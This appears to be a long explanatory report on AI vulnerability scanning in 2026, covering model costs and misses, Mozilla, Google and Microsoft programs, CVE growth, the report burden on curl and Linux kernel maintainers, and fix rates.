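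Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm by running a program, but by Stenberg's count they accounted for only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project had confirmed in 2026. For most of the others, people had to decide what behavior the project promises its users.

Asking a model to separate bugs from vulnerabilities may help. DeepSec's instructions call for both, with different labels, and Galea Curmi and Wilde then had each label reviewed. They counted a crash as a vulnerability if an attacker's input could cause it, and as an ordinary bug if it required a faulty internal settings file. By that rule, nearly two-thirds of the 776 genuine flaws in their main comparison were ordinary bugs. The maintainers might have classified some of them differently, since they know how people use the program.

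### What a validated finding costs

The models themselves are cheap to run. Galea Curmi and Wilde paid between $0.01 and $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 cost $1.25 per vulnerability, or about $108 for a full run, and the accurate DeepSeek model cost $0.50 per vulnerability. The cheapest, Google's small Gemma-4-31B, found 21 vulnerabilities per run for a total of about $0.22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.11 per vulnerability, and only one other model found more.

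These prices cover finding the flaws and the model's recheck of its findings. They exclude removing duplicates, independent review and producing working demonstrations, and some are estimates based on the amount of text a model processed. They come from a single program of moderate size, so they may not apply to an operating system or a browser.

If a person has to check each report, the price of the model hardly matters. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs one hour per report. With the DeepSeek model, a validated vulnerability then costs about $106, of which 50 cents is for the model. MiniMax-M3 costs only 28 cents per vulnerability to run, but over a third of its reports were false, and the time spent checking them raises the total to about $153. In the curl scan, nine reports contained one vulnerability, and at that rate the total would be about $900.

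Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. The company prioritizes findings that look high or critical in severity, so the 94.2% precision may not hold for the rest. Better automatic checks could reduce the reviewing work, but a check that can only confirm a crash would leave the curl maintainers with most of that work still to do.

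### Flaws that the models missed

Nobody knows what share of a real program's flaws an AI system finds, but Galea Curmi and Wilde's study shows that each system misses many. GLM-5.3 found the most, but two runs of it found only 160 (60%) of the 265 vulnerabilities that the 24 combinations found between them. Thirty-eight vulnerabilities were each found by only one model. An attacker using a different model from the defender's could therefore find flaws the defender missed.

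The models also varied from one run to the next. The DeepSeek model found 49 vulnerabilities in its first run and 51 in its second, with 36 in common. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two catches by multiplying the number of animals in each and dividing by the number caught both times. The same calculation here gives 49 × 51 / 36, or about 69 vulnerabilities in the whole program, but the true number is at least 265. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the second search is as likely to find one flaw as another, whereas a model tends to find the same easy flaws again and miss the same difficult ones. A second run that finds few new flaws is therefore poor evidence that the program has few left.

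Even the 265 are incomplete. The researchers confirmed another 65 flaws, including ordinary bugs, that were missing from the main results. They found 27 of these by reviewing findings that the models had discarded, and the rest in related experiments.

The second look that makes models more precise is a major reason for such losses. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed 1,232 findings that 12 of the models had explicitly rejected, and 680 turned out to be true. Many were duplicates of findings that the model had kept, so the models lost fewer than 680 flaws. These models discarded about one in ten of the genuine flaws they had found. The DeepSeek model discarded more than twice that share, which helps explain why it had so few false reports and found comparatively few vulnerabilities.

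Tests with known flaws allow a more direct measurement. The researchers gave the models old versions of 21 C and C++ files, each with a vulnerability that people had since found and fixed, without describing the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 14 of the 21, and Cursor's Composer-2.5 found 17. With information about how each program's functions connected, they found 15 and 19. So GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the vulnerabilities even when given the right file. It might miss more in new code, because it may have seen these published flaws during training, and because someone would first have to choose the right file.

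## AI vulnerability finders in companies' own development work

A company that scans its own code has advantages over an outsider. Its developers know what the software is supposed to do, they can change it without asking anyone, and they decide when to release a new version. But companies had the same advantages when they ran static analyzers, and their developers still did not act on many of the warnings.

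### An AI detector in the code editor

Early AI detectors had much the same problems. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) had 17 professional developers at Microsoft try DeepVulGuard, an extension to a popular code editor, on their own projects. A small language model, trained on 1.3 million warnings from an existing static analyzer, marked suspicious lines. OpenAI's GPT-4 then checked whether each marked piece of code contained the suspected flaw. If GPT-4 answered yes, the developer saw a warning with an explanation and could ask for a repair.

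The researchers had read the earlier studies of static analyzers and gave their tool much of what developers had asked for, including suggested fixes and a way to ignore individual warnings. On a benchmark of 380 known vulnerabilities, 80% of the tool's warnings were correct, but it found only 32% of the vulnerabilities.

It did far worse on the developers' own code. They commented on 51 of the full tool's warnings and considered only 18% of them useful. The number of warnings was not the problem, since they scanned 1.7 million lines and got 170 warnings, or one for every 10,000 lines.

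About half of the 51 warnings were wrong because the tool lacked context. It examined one function at a time, so in the photo viewer it would have flagged the copying instruction even if another function had already checked the caption's length. In one real case, it warned that a program might send users to a malicious web address, but the address came from a database that outsiders could not change. In most of the other bad warnings, the tool mistook harmless code for a flaw, for example by taking ordinary fixed text for a password.

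Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmark and real use to this missing context and to programming languages that were rare in the training data. Ordinary code also has far fewer flaws than a collection of known vulnerabilities, which probably contributed to the gap.

The suggested repairs were little better. Developers discussed 24 of them and considered a quarter useful. They rejected about a fifth for ignoring the project's own style or existing functions, for example by adding a new input-checking routine when the project already had one. Many of these rejected repairs would have passed a test that only runs the repaired program.

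Some complaints were unrelated to accuracy. Developers had to start each scan by hand, and 14 of the 17 said the tool would be more useful if it ran in the background or whenever they built or saved their work. One said they never reached a point in the day where they thought, "I'm just gonna stop now and go check for security issues". DeepVulGuard also often explained too much, whereas static analyzers had explained too little. One developer stopped reading its explanations after a line or two. Another agreed that a warning was correct but dismissed it because an attacker who could read the flagged file could already read many other secrets.

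Ten of the 17 participants said they would keep using the tool. They may have been more patient than most, since over half had experience developing static analysis tools and each used DeepVulGuard for only about half an hour. The accuracy figures are now out of date, because the agents of 2026 can follow a value through several functions and test suspected vulnerabilities. But a more accurate model alone would not have fixed the complaints about manual scans and long explanations.

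### How Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in a month

Mozilla also tried models of that generation on high-risk parts of Firefox, but they produced too many false positives for it to expand the work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the later improvement to better models and to agents that can write and run a test for each suspected bug.

The work started when Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity, as Pesoli and colleagues report. After fixing the bugs Anthropic sent in February 2026, Mozilla built its own system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment.

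The engineers began with small experiments, asking Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the closed-off process that runs each website. They watched the agent work and adjusted its instructions. Then they ran many agents at once, each on a temporary machine with one file to search. They kept the basic instruction simple, telling each agent that its part of the code contained a bug and asking it to find the bug and build a test case.

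One of the resulting tests, a very small web page containing a table, exposed a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years. Firefox limits how many rows a table cell can span, but a special value of zero let the cell get around the limit. When the page added more than 65,535 rows, the count no longer fitted in the space Firefox had set aside for it, much as in the FFmpeg flaw described earlier.

Mozilla stresses that besides finding the bugs, it had to connect the agents to the rest of its security work, so that each finding was compared with known bugs, entered in the bug tracker, triaged and fixed, and the fix was shipped. This took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers who received the reports. Once the process worked, switching to a stronger model was easy, and Mozilla was ready when it got access to Mythos Preview.

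In 2025 Mozilla had typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and about four-fifths of them came from the new system:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
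| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

More than 100 people contributed code to this effort. Others built the system, triaged reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases, and Mozilla describes "a lot of work and long days". If 100 people shared the 423 fixes equally, each would write about four, while a project with two volunteer maintainers would need more than 200 from each.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a memory error high if its memory checker detects the error and ordinary browsing could trigger it, and it generally does not try to build an attack. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer. This policy saves a lot of triage. The curl maintainers had to decide for each report whether an attacker could realistically use the bug, while Mozilla assumes that somebody eventually could and spends the time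 on repairs.

Mozilla's success is surprising given what happened with static analyzers. Most of these bugs were in old code, and some were 15 or 20 years old. Developers at Google and Facebook had left most warnings about old code unfixed, even during the week Google set aside for FindBugs. Firefox's developers had taken a median of 124 days to fix the Coverity warnings that they did fix, but they found and fixed the 271 bugs between February and late April.

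The comparison has limits. Many of the Coverity warnings concerned minor problems, and Mozilla's count of 271 includes only bugs it fixed, so it doesn't show how many reports developers rejected or postponed. Mozilla also treated the work as urgent, which would have helped get any tool's findings fixed. Still, Mozilla's developers had two advantages that Google's developers lacked with their FindBugs lists. Test cases that crashed the browser showed that a bug was real, and the people running the agents worked closely with those writing the fixes.

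### AI triage and repair at Google and Microsoft

Google has gone further in using AI for the steps after a bug is found. *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The average of 536 per version is more than eleven times the average for those 23. The total probably includes bugs reported by outsiders, who by March 2026 had already sent Chrome more reports that year than in all of 2025.

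Triage used to take a person from five minutes to half an hour or more per report. An automated system now discards spam and duplicates, runs any test case on the affected versions of Chrome, estimates the severity and works out when the bug first appeared. It then assigns the report to a developer, so somebody is responsible even for old code. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month, but says the saving is hard to measure.

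For most vulnerabilities, one AI agent then writes several possible repairs and another picks the best. Other agents can save a developer weeks by writing the tests, which have to work on every kind of device Chrome supports. The developer who reviews the repair therefore gets proposed code and tests as well as a description of the problem, rather than just a line number and the name of a broken rule. The agents follow Chrome's style rules and local coding habits, so their repairs may avoid the objection that Microsoft's developers had to many of DeepVulGuard's.

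Google also encourages developers to write down which parts of a program may trust which inputs. A separate AI critic reads these notes when it judges a finding. This partly addresses the problem of the shared photo album, where an agent cannot tell a flaw from a deliberate choice, but it depends on developers keeping the notes accurate.

Google's AI tools scan changes to Chrome every 24 hours to keep new flaws from accumulating. In May 2026 they blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Tricorder and Infer worked in a similar way. Google does not report how many false alarms the tools raised or how many comments developers ignored, so the developers' response cannot be compared with Infer's 70% fix rate.

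Microsoft has published less about its results. Its *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), on the monthly security update for May, says that Microsoft itself found a larger share of the flaws than in previous months, many of them with AI, but gives no numbers. The company added automatic checks of whether a flaw can be reproduced and how severe it is, so that engineers receive fewer poor reports.

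Microsoft's new scanner combines more than 100 specialised agents and several models. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the scanner found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false positives. The scanner also found 96% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component, and all of those in another. DeepVulGuard had found 32% on its benchmark, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The models may have learned about the old Windows flaws during training. They could not have learned about the flaws in the private program that way, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

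### What the rise in CVE records shows

The public list of vulnerabilities covers more than these three companies. It gained 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues divided the records by who issued them. Software companies and open-source projects can issue records for their own software, while researchers, bug bounty programs and other third parties issue them for someone else's software.

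Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, while third-party records rose by a factor of 1.6. If these two groups cover all the records, the first grew from roughly 22,000 to 61,000 and the second from 18,000 to 28,000, so the first group accounts for about four-fifths of the increase.

This reversed an earlier trend. Since 2022, third-party records had grown faster than code owners' records, which had never grown more than 1.3 times in a year between 2019 and 2025. Code owners had access to their own code throughout, so access cannot explain the sudden change. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have probably gained the most from AI so far.

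However, the organisation that issues a record often did not find the flaw. Google issues the record for a Chrome bug even if an outsider reported it. Outsiders were more active in 2026, when the records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. The researchers' group of code owners also includes hosting services, which may issue records for their customers' code. Two-thirds of the total increase came from six issuers: GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

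Most records also don't show whether anyone used AI. Only 2,290 of the records from 2026 name an AI system as the finder. That is less than 5% of the increase, although many finders presumably didn't mention their tools. Mozilla's figures are better evidence that code owners benefited, because they separate internal findings from outside reports. Outsiders reported only about a tenth of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April.

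### Why more records do not prove greater safety

A company's CVE count can rise sharply just because the company changes how it records bugs. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs into three CVE records. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. Under the new practice, the same 316 bugs could have produced about a hundred times as many records, though Firefox would have been no safer. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against using CVE counts alone to measure security, because companies do not have to issue records for flaws they find themselves. Some companies may have fixed such flaws silently for years and only recently started to list them.

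The rise does not seem to consist mainly of trivial bugs. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of records rated high or critical grew from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and that it also grew when they compared the same issuers. But a fixed flaw, even a severe one, is little evidence of how many remain. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, counts 167 fixes in the Firefox version of 27 October, 108 of them rated high, so Mozilla was still finding many flaws six months after the 271. Some of those flaws may have been new, and some may have been old ones that only newer models could find.

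A more direct sign of safety would be a search of constant strength finding fewer vulnerabilities, or attempted attacks failing. Mozilla has some evidence of failed attacks. Outside researchers had escaped from Firefox's closed-off process several times by altering templates that the main program relied on. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case. Its engineers later saw many attempts at the same trick in the agents' logs, and the change had blocked all of them.

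### Companies with fewer people and more code

Mozilla advises every software developer to start scanning now with simple instructions and an ordinary model. Even a small company can afford this. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, a full run with GPT-5.5 cost about $108 and found 86 or 87 vulnerabilities. If each takes half a day to check, repair and test, one developer would need more than 40 days to deal with them all. Mozilla found that other projects might reuse the part of its system that searches for bugs, but the steps after that have to suit the particular program and team. A company without security staff has nobody to build those later steps.

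Many organisations are in this position. For a 2026 survey, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, questioned 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that only 30% of teams had a dedicated team or role for AI-related security threats. Of the teams that had one, 43% fixed most new security alerts right away, compared with 23% of those without. By that measure, about 29% of all teams kept up with new alerts.

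Teams with a dedicated role probably also have more money and more developers, so hiring one person might not close the gap. Even the 43% is low. The most common reason respondents gave for postponing fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). A more accurate scanner would help with neither, though AI-written tests like Google's might reduce the risk of breakage.

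Developers are meanwhile using AI to write code faster. In the survey, 58% said their organisation or project shipped code faster than security review could keep up. Sixty percent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, while 16% said the opposite. Each component needs updates for as long as the program uses it. Components also often bring in further components, which teams reviewed only about half the time. Among practitioners, 83% worried about the extra maintenance and 44% felt prepared for it.

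The chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, wrote the OpenSSF article and recommends getting components from a vetted source. The results are also opinions about workload rather than measurements of code. But they point to a limit on what scanning can do. If a program has 300 vulnerabilities, and its developers fix 20 a month while adding 10 new ones, they will clear the backlog in 30 months. If AI lets them write code twice as fast with the same number of mistakes per line, they will add 20 a month and the backlog will never shrink. A scanner that catches half of the new mistakes before release would restore the original pace if the developers act on its warnings.

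## Open-source maintainers and the volume of reports

Mozilla could spread its 423 fixes over more than 100 people, but the curl project had a security team of seven when AI-written reports began to pile up in 2025. Stenberg, curl's founder, has done much of the work since. At first most of the reports were wrong. By spring 2026 most described real problems, and the maintainers found these harder to cope with than the wrong ones.

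### What happened to curl

In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The team usually replied within an hour and quickly closed most of the reports. Only about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. Many of the rest were what maintainers call "slop", reports of flaws that a language model had invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of talk slides, gives an example in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging output were all made up.

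The curl project had been paying for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne. On 1 February 2026 it stopped paying and moved its security reports to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Stenberg soon called the move to GitHub a mistake in a blog post, *curl security moves again* (2026), and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before the slop. Many of the other reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some slop, but reports to the Linux kernel improved at about the same time, so better models were probably the main reason for the improvement.

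| Date | Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | About 5% of the year's reports valid |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% of reports confirmed |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | 12 waiting for the next release, halfway through the cycle |
| July 2026 | None accepted | |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | 24 published in one release |
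| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | None of the 8 confirmed |
| Week to 5 December 2026 | 25 in one batch from Anthropic's scanner, plus others | 19 waiting for the next release |

Curl's 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. A week earlier, Stenberg (2026) had announced 22 of them in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, including one rated high. Curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021. Anthropic had found the high-rated vulnerability, and the team brought the release forward because of it.

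By early May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in almost thirty years. Judging by its running totals, it published another 51 by mid-October.

### Why better reports made more work

A maintainer can close a report within minutes if it describes a function that does not exist. If the function exists and the program does crash, someone has to work out whether an attacker could cause the crash and what they would gain from it. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer.

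*curl up 2026 summary* (2026), also from Stenberg's blog, lists the remaining tasks for a confirmed vulnerability. The team writes a fix, finds out which version introduced the flaw, writes a detailed public notice and discusses all of this with the reporter. The fix itself is usually quick. The team also fixes three older versions that it still supports, so the 24 vulnerabilities in October needed another 55 patches.

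More accurate reports can increase maintainers' workload. Suppose a project gets eight reports a week and its maintainers have 30 hours a week to handle them. If six reports are obvious slop that takes half an hour each, and the other two are plausible and take six hours each, the work takes 15 hours. If all eight are plausible, it takes 48 hours. The maintainers can then finish only five, leaving three more unhandled each week, or 156 in a year.

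The wait for a new report to be handled would also grow, passing the usual 90-day disclosure deadline after about five months and reaching about 31 weeks after a year. To stop the backlog growing, the maintainers would need 18 more hours a week, a handling time below four hours per report, or no more than five reports a week. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured at curl.

Curl's maintainers avoided such a backlog by trying to handle reports as fast as they arrived, but other work suffered. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and by late May he was spending nearly all of his days on security reports. His wife worried about his working hours for the first time, and he was concerned that his teammates would burn out.

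Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore reports written by AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answers that the reports are now usually accurate, and that leaving a real vulnerability open because of how somebody found it would betray curl's users. Some maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have promised their customers secure releases. Many developers left analyzer warnings unread for years, but curl's maintainers don't think they can ignore a report with proof of a flaw, especially when someone else using the same model may find it too.

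The cost of checking can be a problem for companies too. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting repairs.

### The Linux kernel and other projects

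The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, but its private security list went through the same change. Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the list, described the change in a message quoted by Willison (2026). The list got two or three reports a week around 2024 and about ten a week in 2025, and slop accounted for the increase. In early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. These reports were in addition to those syzbot publishes.

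Duplicate reports became a separate problem. Tarreau said that two people finding the same bug had "never happened before" but now happened every day. Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable versions, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Slashdot (2026) quoted Torvalds as saying that the list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", with people spending their time forwarding messages and telling bug reporters that the bug had already been fixed a week or a month earlier.

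Recognising a duplicate is quicker than investigating a new flaw, but still takes time. If two of the model's eight weekly reports are duplicates and take an hour each, the total falls from 48 hours to 38, which is still more than the maintainers have.

Reports are also spread unevenly across the kernel. Its networking code was "taking the brunt" of them, according to the description of the Netdev conference talk *llms and the kernel security process*. A networking maintainer cannot easily hand the work to someone who maintains a graphics driver.

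The Russian news report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives Kroah-Hartman's figures for kernel fixes with CVE records. These averaged about 500 per version from 6.9 to 6.19, then passed 1,000 in version 7.0 and 1,500 in version 7.2. The kernel team gives a record to almost any fix that might matter for security, so most of these flaws were probably not dangerous, but someone still had to write and review every fix.

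Reports to the kernel also seem to be less accurate than those from the best systems described earlier. In an August talk summarised in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), Kroah-Hartman said that even the best models raised false alarms a quarter to a third of the time, and that only people who knew the code well could tell which reports were wrong. The difference is plausible, since many outsiders run a model without checks like those Anthropic and Mozilla have built.

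Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing more and better reports, and people from 27 projects said yes, including Python, git, Django, Wireshark and Firefox. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers with a problem were more likely to answer. Not all of these projects were overwhelmed. Mozilla, for example, had the staff to handle the reports for Firefox.

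The encryption library wolfSSL was another of the 27, although 97% of the reports in one set sent to it proved correct. Its place on the list suggests that even very accurate reports come with a rise in volume, but doesn't show whether wolfSSL's developers struggled with them.

Some important projects were short of people anyway. In October the maintainers of Mbed TLS, another encryption library, announced that they would stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg doubted that a new team would take over in time, and said curl might have to drop support for it. He did not blame the maintainers' departure on vulnerability reports, but a project losing its maintainers could hardly handle more of them.

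### Asking reporters to do more

Maintainers can spend less time on each report by making reporters do more of the checking. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* requires every report to include the affected versions, a description of the problem and a way to reproduce it. Reporters who used AI should also have the model write a fix, and should test it before reporting the bug. Maintainers may ignore reports that do not meet these conditions.

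The Linux kernel developers tightened their rules for reports at the end of November. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that newcomers must now send a single report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. If they leave a maintainer's question unanswered for more than seven days, the team will probably drop the report. These rules make it harder to send maintainers hundreds of findings to sort through.

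Asking reporters for proof works well against invented flaws but less well against trivial ones, because models can now build a convincing demonstration of a bug that no attacker could use. Stenberg says that producing a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, and now takes "just a prompt or two". Asking for a patch should save more time, but only if the patch is good. Anthropic's scanner suggested patches for many of its 45 curl findings. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the long report and write the patch.

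Curl's experience with Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, shows how much a careful reporter can help. Skilled people check and select Aisle's findings before a maintainer sees them. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Its employees also contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg has "nothing but positive experiences" working with them.

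Aisle announced in October that fixes for 18 vulnerabilities from its audit were being released that day. If so, three-quarters of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's record release came from a reporter the maintainers welcomed. The maintainers still had to write a public notice for each flaw, but Aisle had already done much of the checking.

The scanner's 45 findings arrived in a single email, and Stenberg had to enter each one separately in curl's bug tracker. He spread this over several days to ease the load on the team. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the genuine problems were still unfixed. Curl had signed up for the scans, whereas projects receive many other bulk reports they never asked for. Even so, Stenberg said he might withdraw if the findings stayed so trivial.

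AI can also do some of the maintainers' work. Curl's maintainers use AI tools to review proposed changes, though a person still approves each one. The kernel has an automated reviewer, Sashiko, that checks the fixes people post. Google's system for Chrome discards duplicates automatically, and a similar system could help with the messages Torvalds complained about. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability is harder to hand over to AI, because the models that write the reports are poor at making that judgement.

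### Handling flaws in public

Several people often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day, so kernel developers no longer try to keep such flaws secret. The kernel's rules require anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as already public. The fix goes straight to the open mailing lists, where more people can test it, while the demonstration of the flaw goes privately to the maintainers.

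Maintainers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, widely used name servers that translate web addresses, seem to have reached a similar view. Coopersmith (2026), a developer at Oracle, wrote that they, like the kernel's maintainers, faced a flood of reports and no longer saw a point in keeping easily found flaws secret.

Curl changed its rules for a different reason. In mid-October Stenberg set aside a Saturday to catch up on reports, but about ten new ones arrived each day that weekend and in the days after. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October people should use curl's public bug tracker to report flaws of low or medium severity. Only reports of high or critical flaws would stay private. In the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity.

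In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) describes how anyone can now comment on whether a reported bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is. He admits that each report takes as much work as before, but hopes more people will share that work. He also wants outsiders to check fixes before a release. After each recent release, researchers had fed the published fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby, which led to more reports.

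Stenberg reported in his newsletter of 21 November that more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and that volunteers were submitting fixes for publicly reported bugs. Some of this increase predates the new policy, and Stenberg thinks AI tools have given newcomers the help and confidence to take part. Newcomers also create work, because somebody has to review what they send. In October, after a rise in poor AI-written changes, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

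The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have a repaired version. Curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so a minor flaw might be visible for most of that time. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it, so he limited the policy to less serious flaws. Secrecy protected users less than it seemed to when several people had already found a flaw, but the new policy gives attackers an advantage when only one careful reporter would have found it.

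Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to adopt a policy like curl's. That policy may suit curl better than most projects, because very few of curl's vulnerabilities are severe and it has enough volunteers to make public discussion useful. A small project could publish its vulnerabilities and get no help fixing them.

Projects can also decline to call trivial bugs vulnerabilities, as curl increasingly does. But they cannot dismiss every minor bug. If curl refuses to issue a CVE record for a true vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will issue it. Kernel developers can also delete old code that few people use. Kroah-Hartman removed one driver after reports of AI-found bugs in it.

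### The July pause

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026, except from paying customers. They told visitors to their HackerOne page to come back in August. Only one person tried to get around this, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the email.

The maintainers felt relieved within days. They took holidays, reviewed features that had been waiting, and returned to neglected parts of the code. Stenberg thought the pause might be the project's best decision in a long while. Several other projects also took time off. The rules for organisations that issue CVE records require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Nobody yet knows whether attackers took advantage of the pause.

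The pause did not noticeably reduce the number of vulnerabilities to deal with. Curl's totals imply that it published 18 in the eight-week release cycle ending in late June, or a little over two a week. It published nine in early September and 24 in October, for a total of 33 in the sixteen weeks after the June release, which is again about two a week. A pause lets maintainers rest and catch up on other work, but in the model above it makes the queue longer unless some reporters give up.

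### Who pays

More paid hours would address the problem directly. Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, and companies that buy support contracts pay for his time and some of the other developers' time. In May he asked more companies that use curl to pay so that the project could hire people to share the load, but he did not expect much to change.

Curl kept helping paying customers during the July pause, so any company worried about a month without security work had a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have assumed, probably correctly, that somebody would fix a serious flaw anyway.

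The large coalition behind Project Glasswing offered curl access to Mythos Preview rather than money. Anthropic had arranged for open-source projects to get this access through the Linux Foundation, and the foundation's Alpha-Omega project approached Stenberg. He signed a contract but never got access, only the small scan described earlier. Free scans help projects that have time to act on the results, but for a project in curl's position they mainly add to the queue of reports.

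The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may shift some of the work from maintainers to manufacturers whose products contain open-source software, because it makes manufacturers responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products, including those in open-source components. A manufacturer that writes a fix for a component must share it with the component's maintainers. However, the law does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers, and it could lead to more reports as companies start to examine the components they use.

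The EU law has also come too late to help with the large number of reports in 2026, since its main duties apply only from December 2027. In September, Kroah-Hartman pointed kernel developers to updated EU guidance, which said that they would not have to start reporting under the law until December 2027 either. He welcomed the extra time to prepare their tools.

### Whether the flood is receding

In his August talk, Kroah-Hartman predicted about 18 busy months while developers work through old flaws, as they did when fuzzers and static analyzers were new. By November, Torvalds thought the worst might be over for the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). BPF developers had been especially slow to fix the bugs syzbot found, but Tom's Hardware reported that they had begun to see more AI-written fixes than bug reports. If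 that spreads, maintainers will spend less time writing fixes and more time reviewing them.

The evidence from curl is mixed. New findings tend to be less serious than earlier ones, and only eight reports arrived in the week to 21 November. But some people had begun to report AI-found problems as ordinary bugs instead, so part of the work had not gone away. Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December describes 25 further findings from Anthropic's scanner, all rated low. The maintainers were preparing a release with 19 vulnerabilities to announce, and put the new findings aside until it was out.

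## How many reported flaws get fixed

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, about one in eight. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first flaws in real software in 2024. Google had reported only 87 of the agent's findings, but code owners had fixed 82 of them.

### Fix rates of AI and human programs

Lbath and colleagues compared several programs that report flaws to outside code owners:

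| Program | Date of count | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero (reports from 2019 to 2021) | February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

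Project Zero is a team of human researchers at Google. FuzzingBrain is another AI system. Patch the Planet is a joint program of OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits. For comparison, developers fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports and 26% of syzbot's within 90 days.

On 22 May, Anthropic counted 97 fixes from its 1,596 reports, a rate of 6%. By November the rate had doubled to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports (71%), according to Anthropic.

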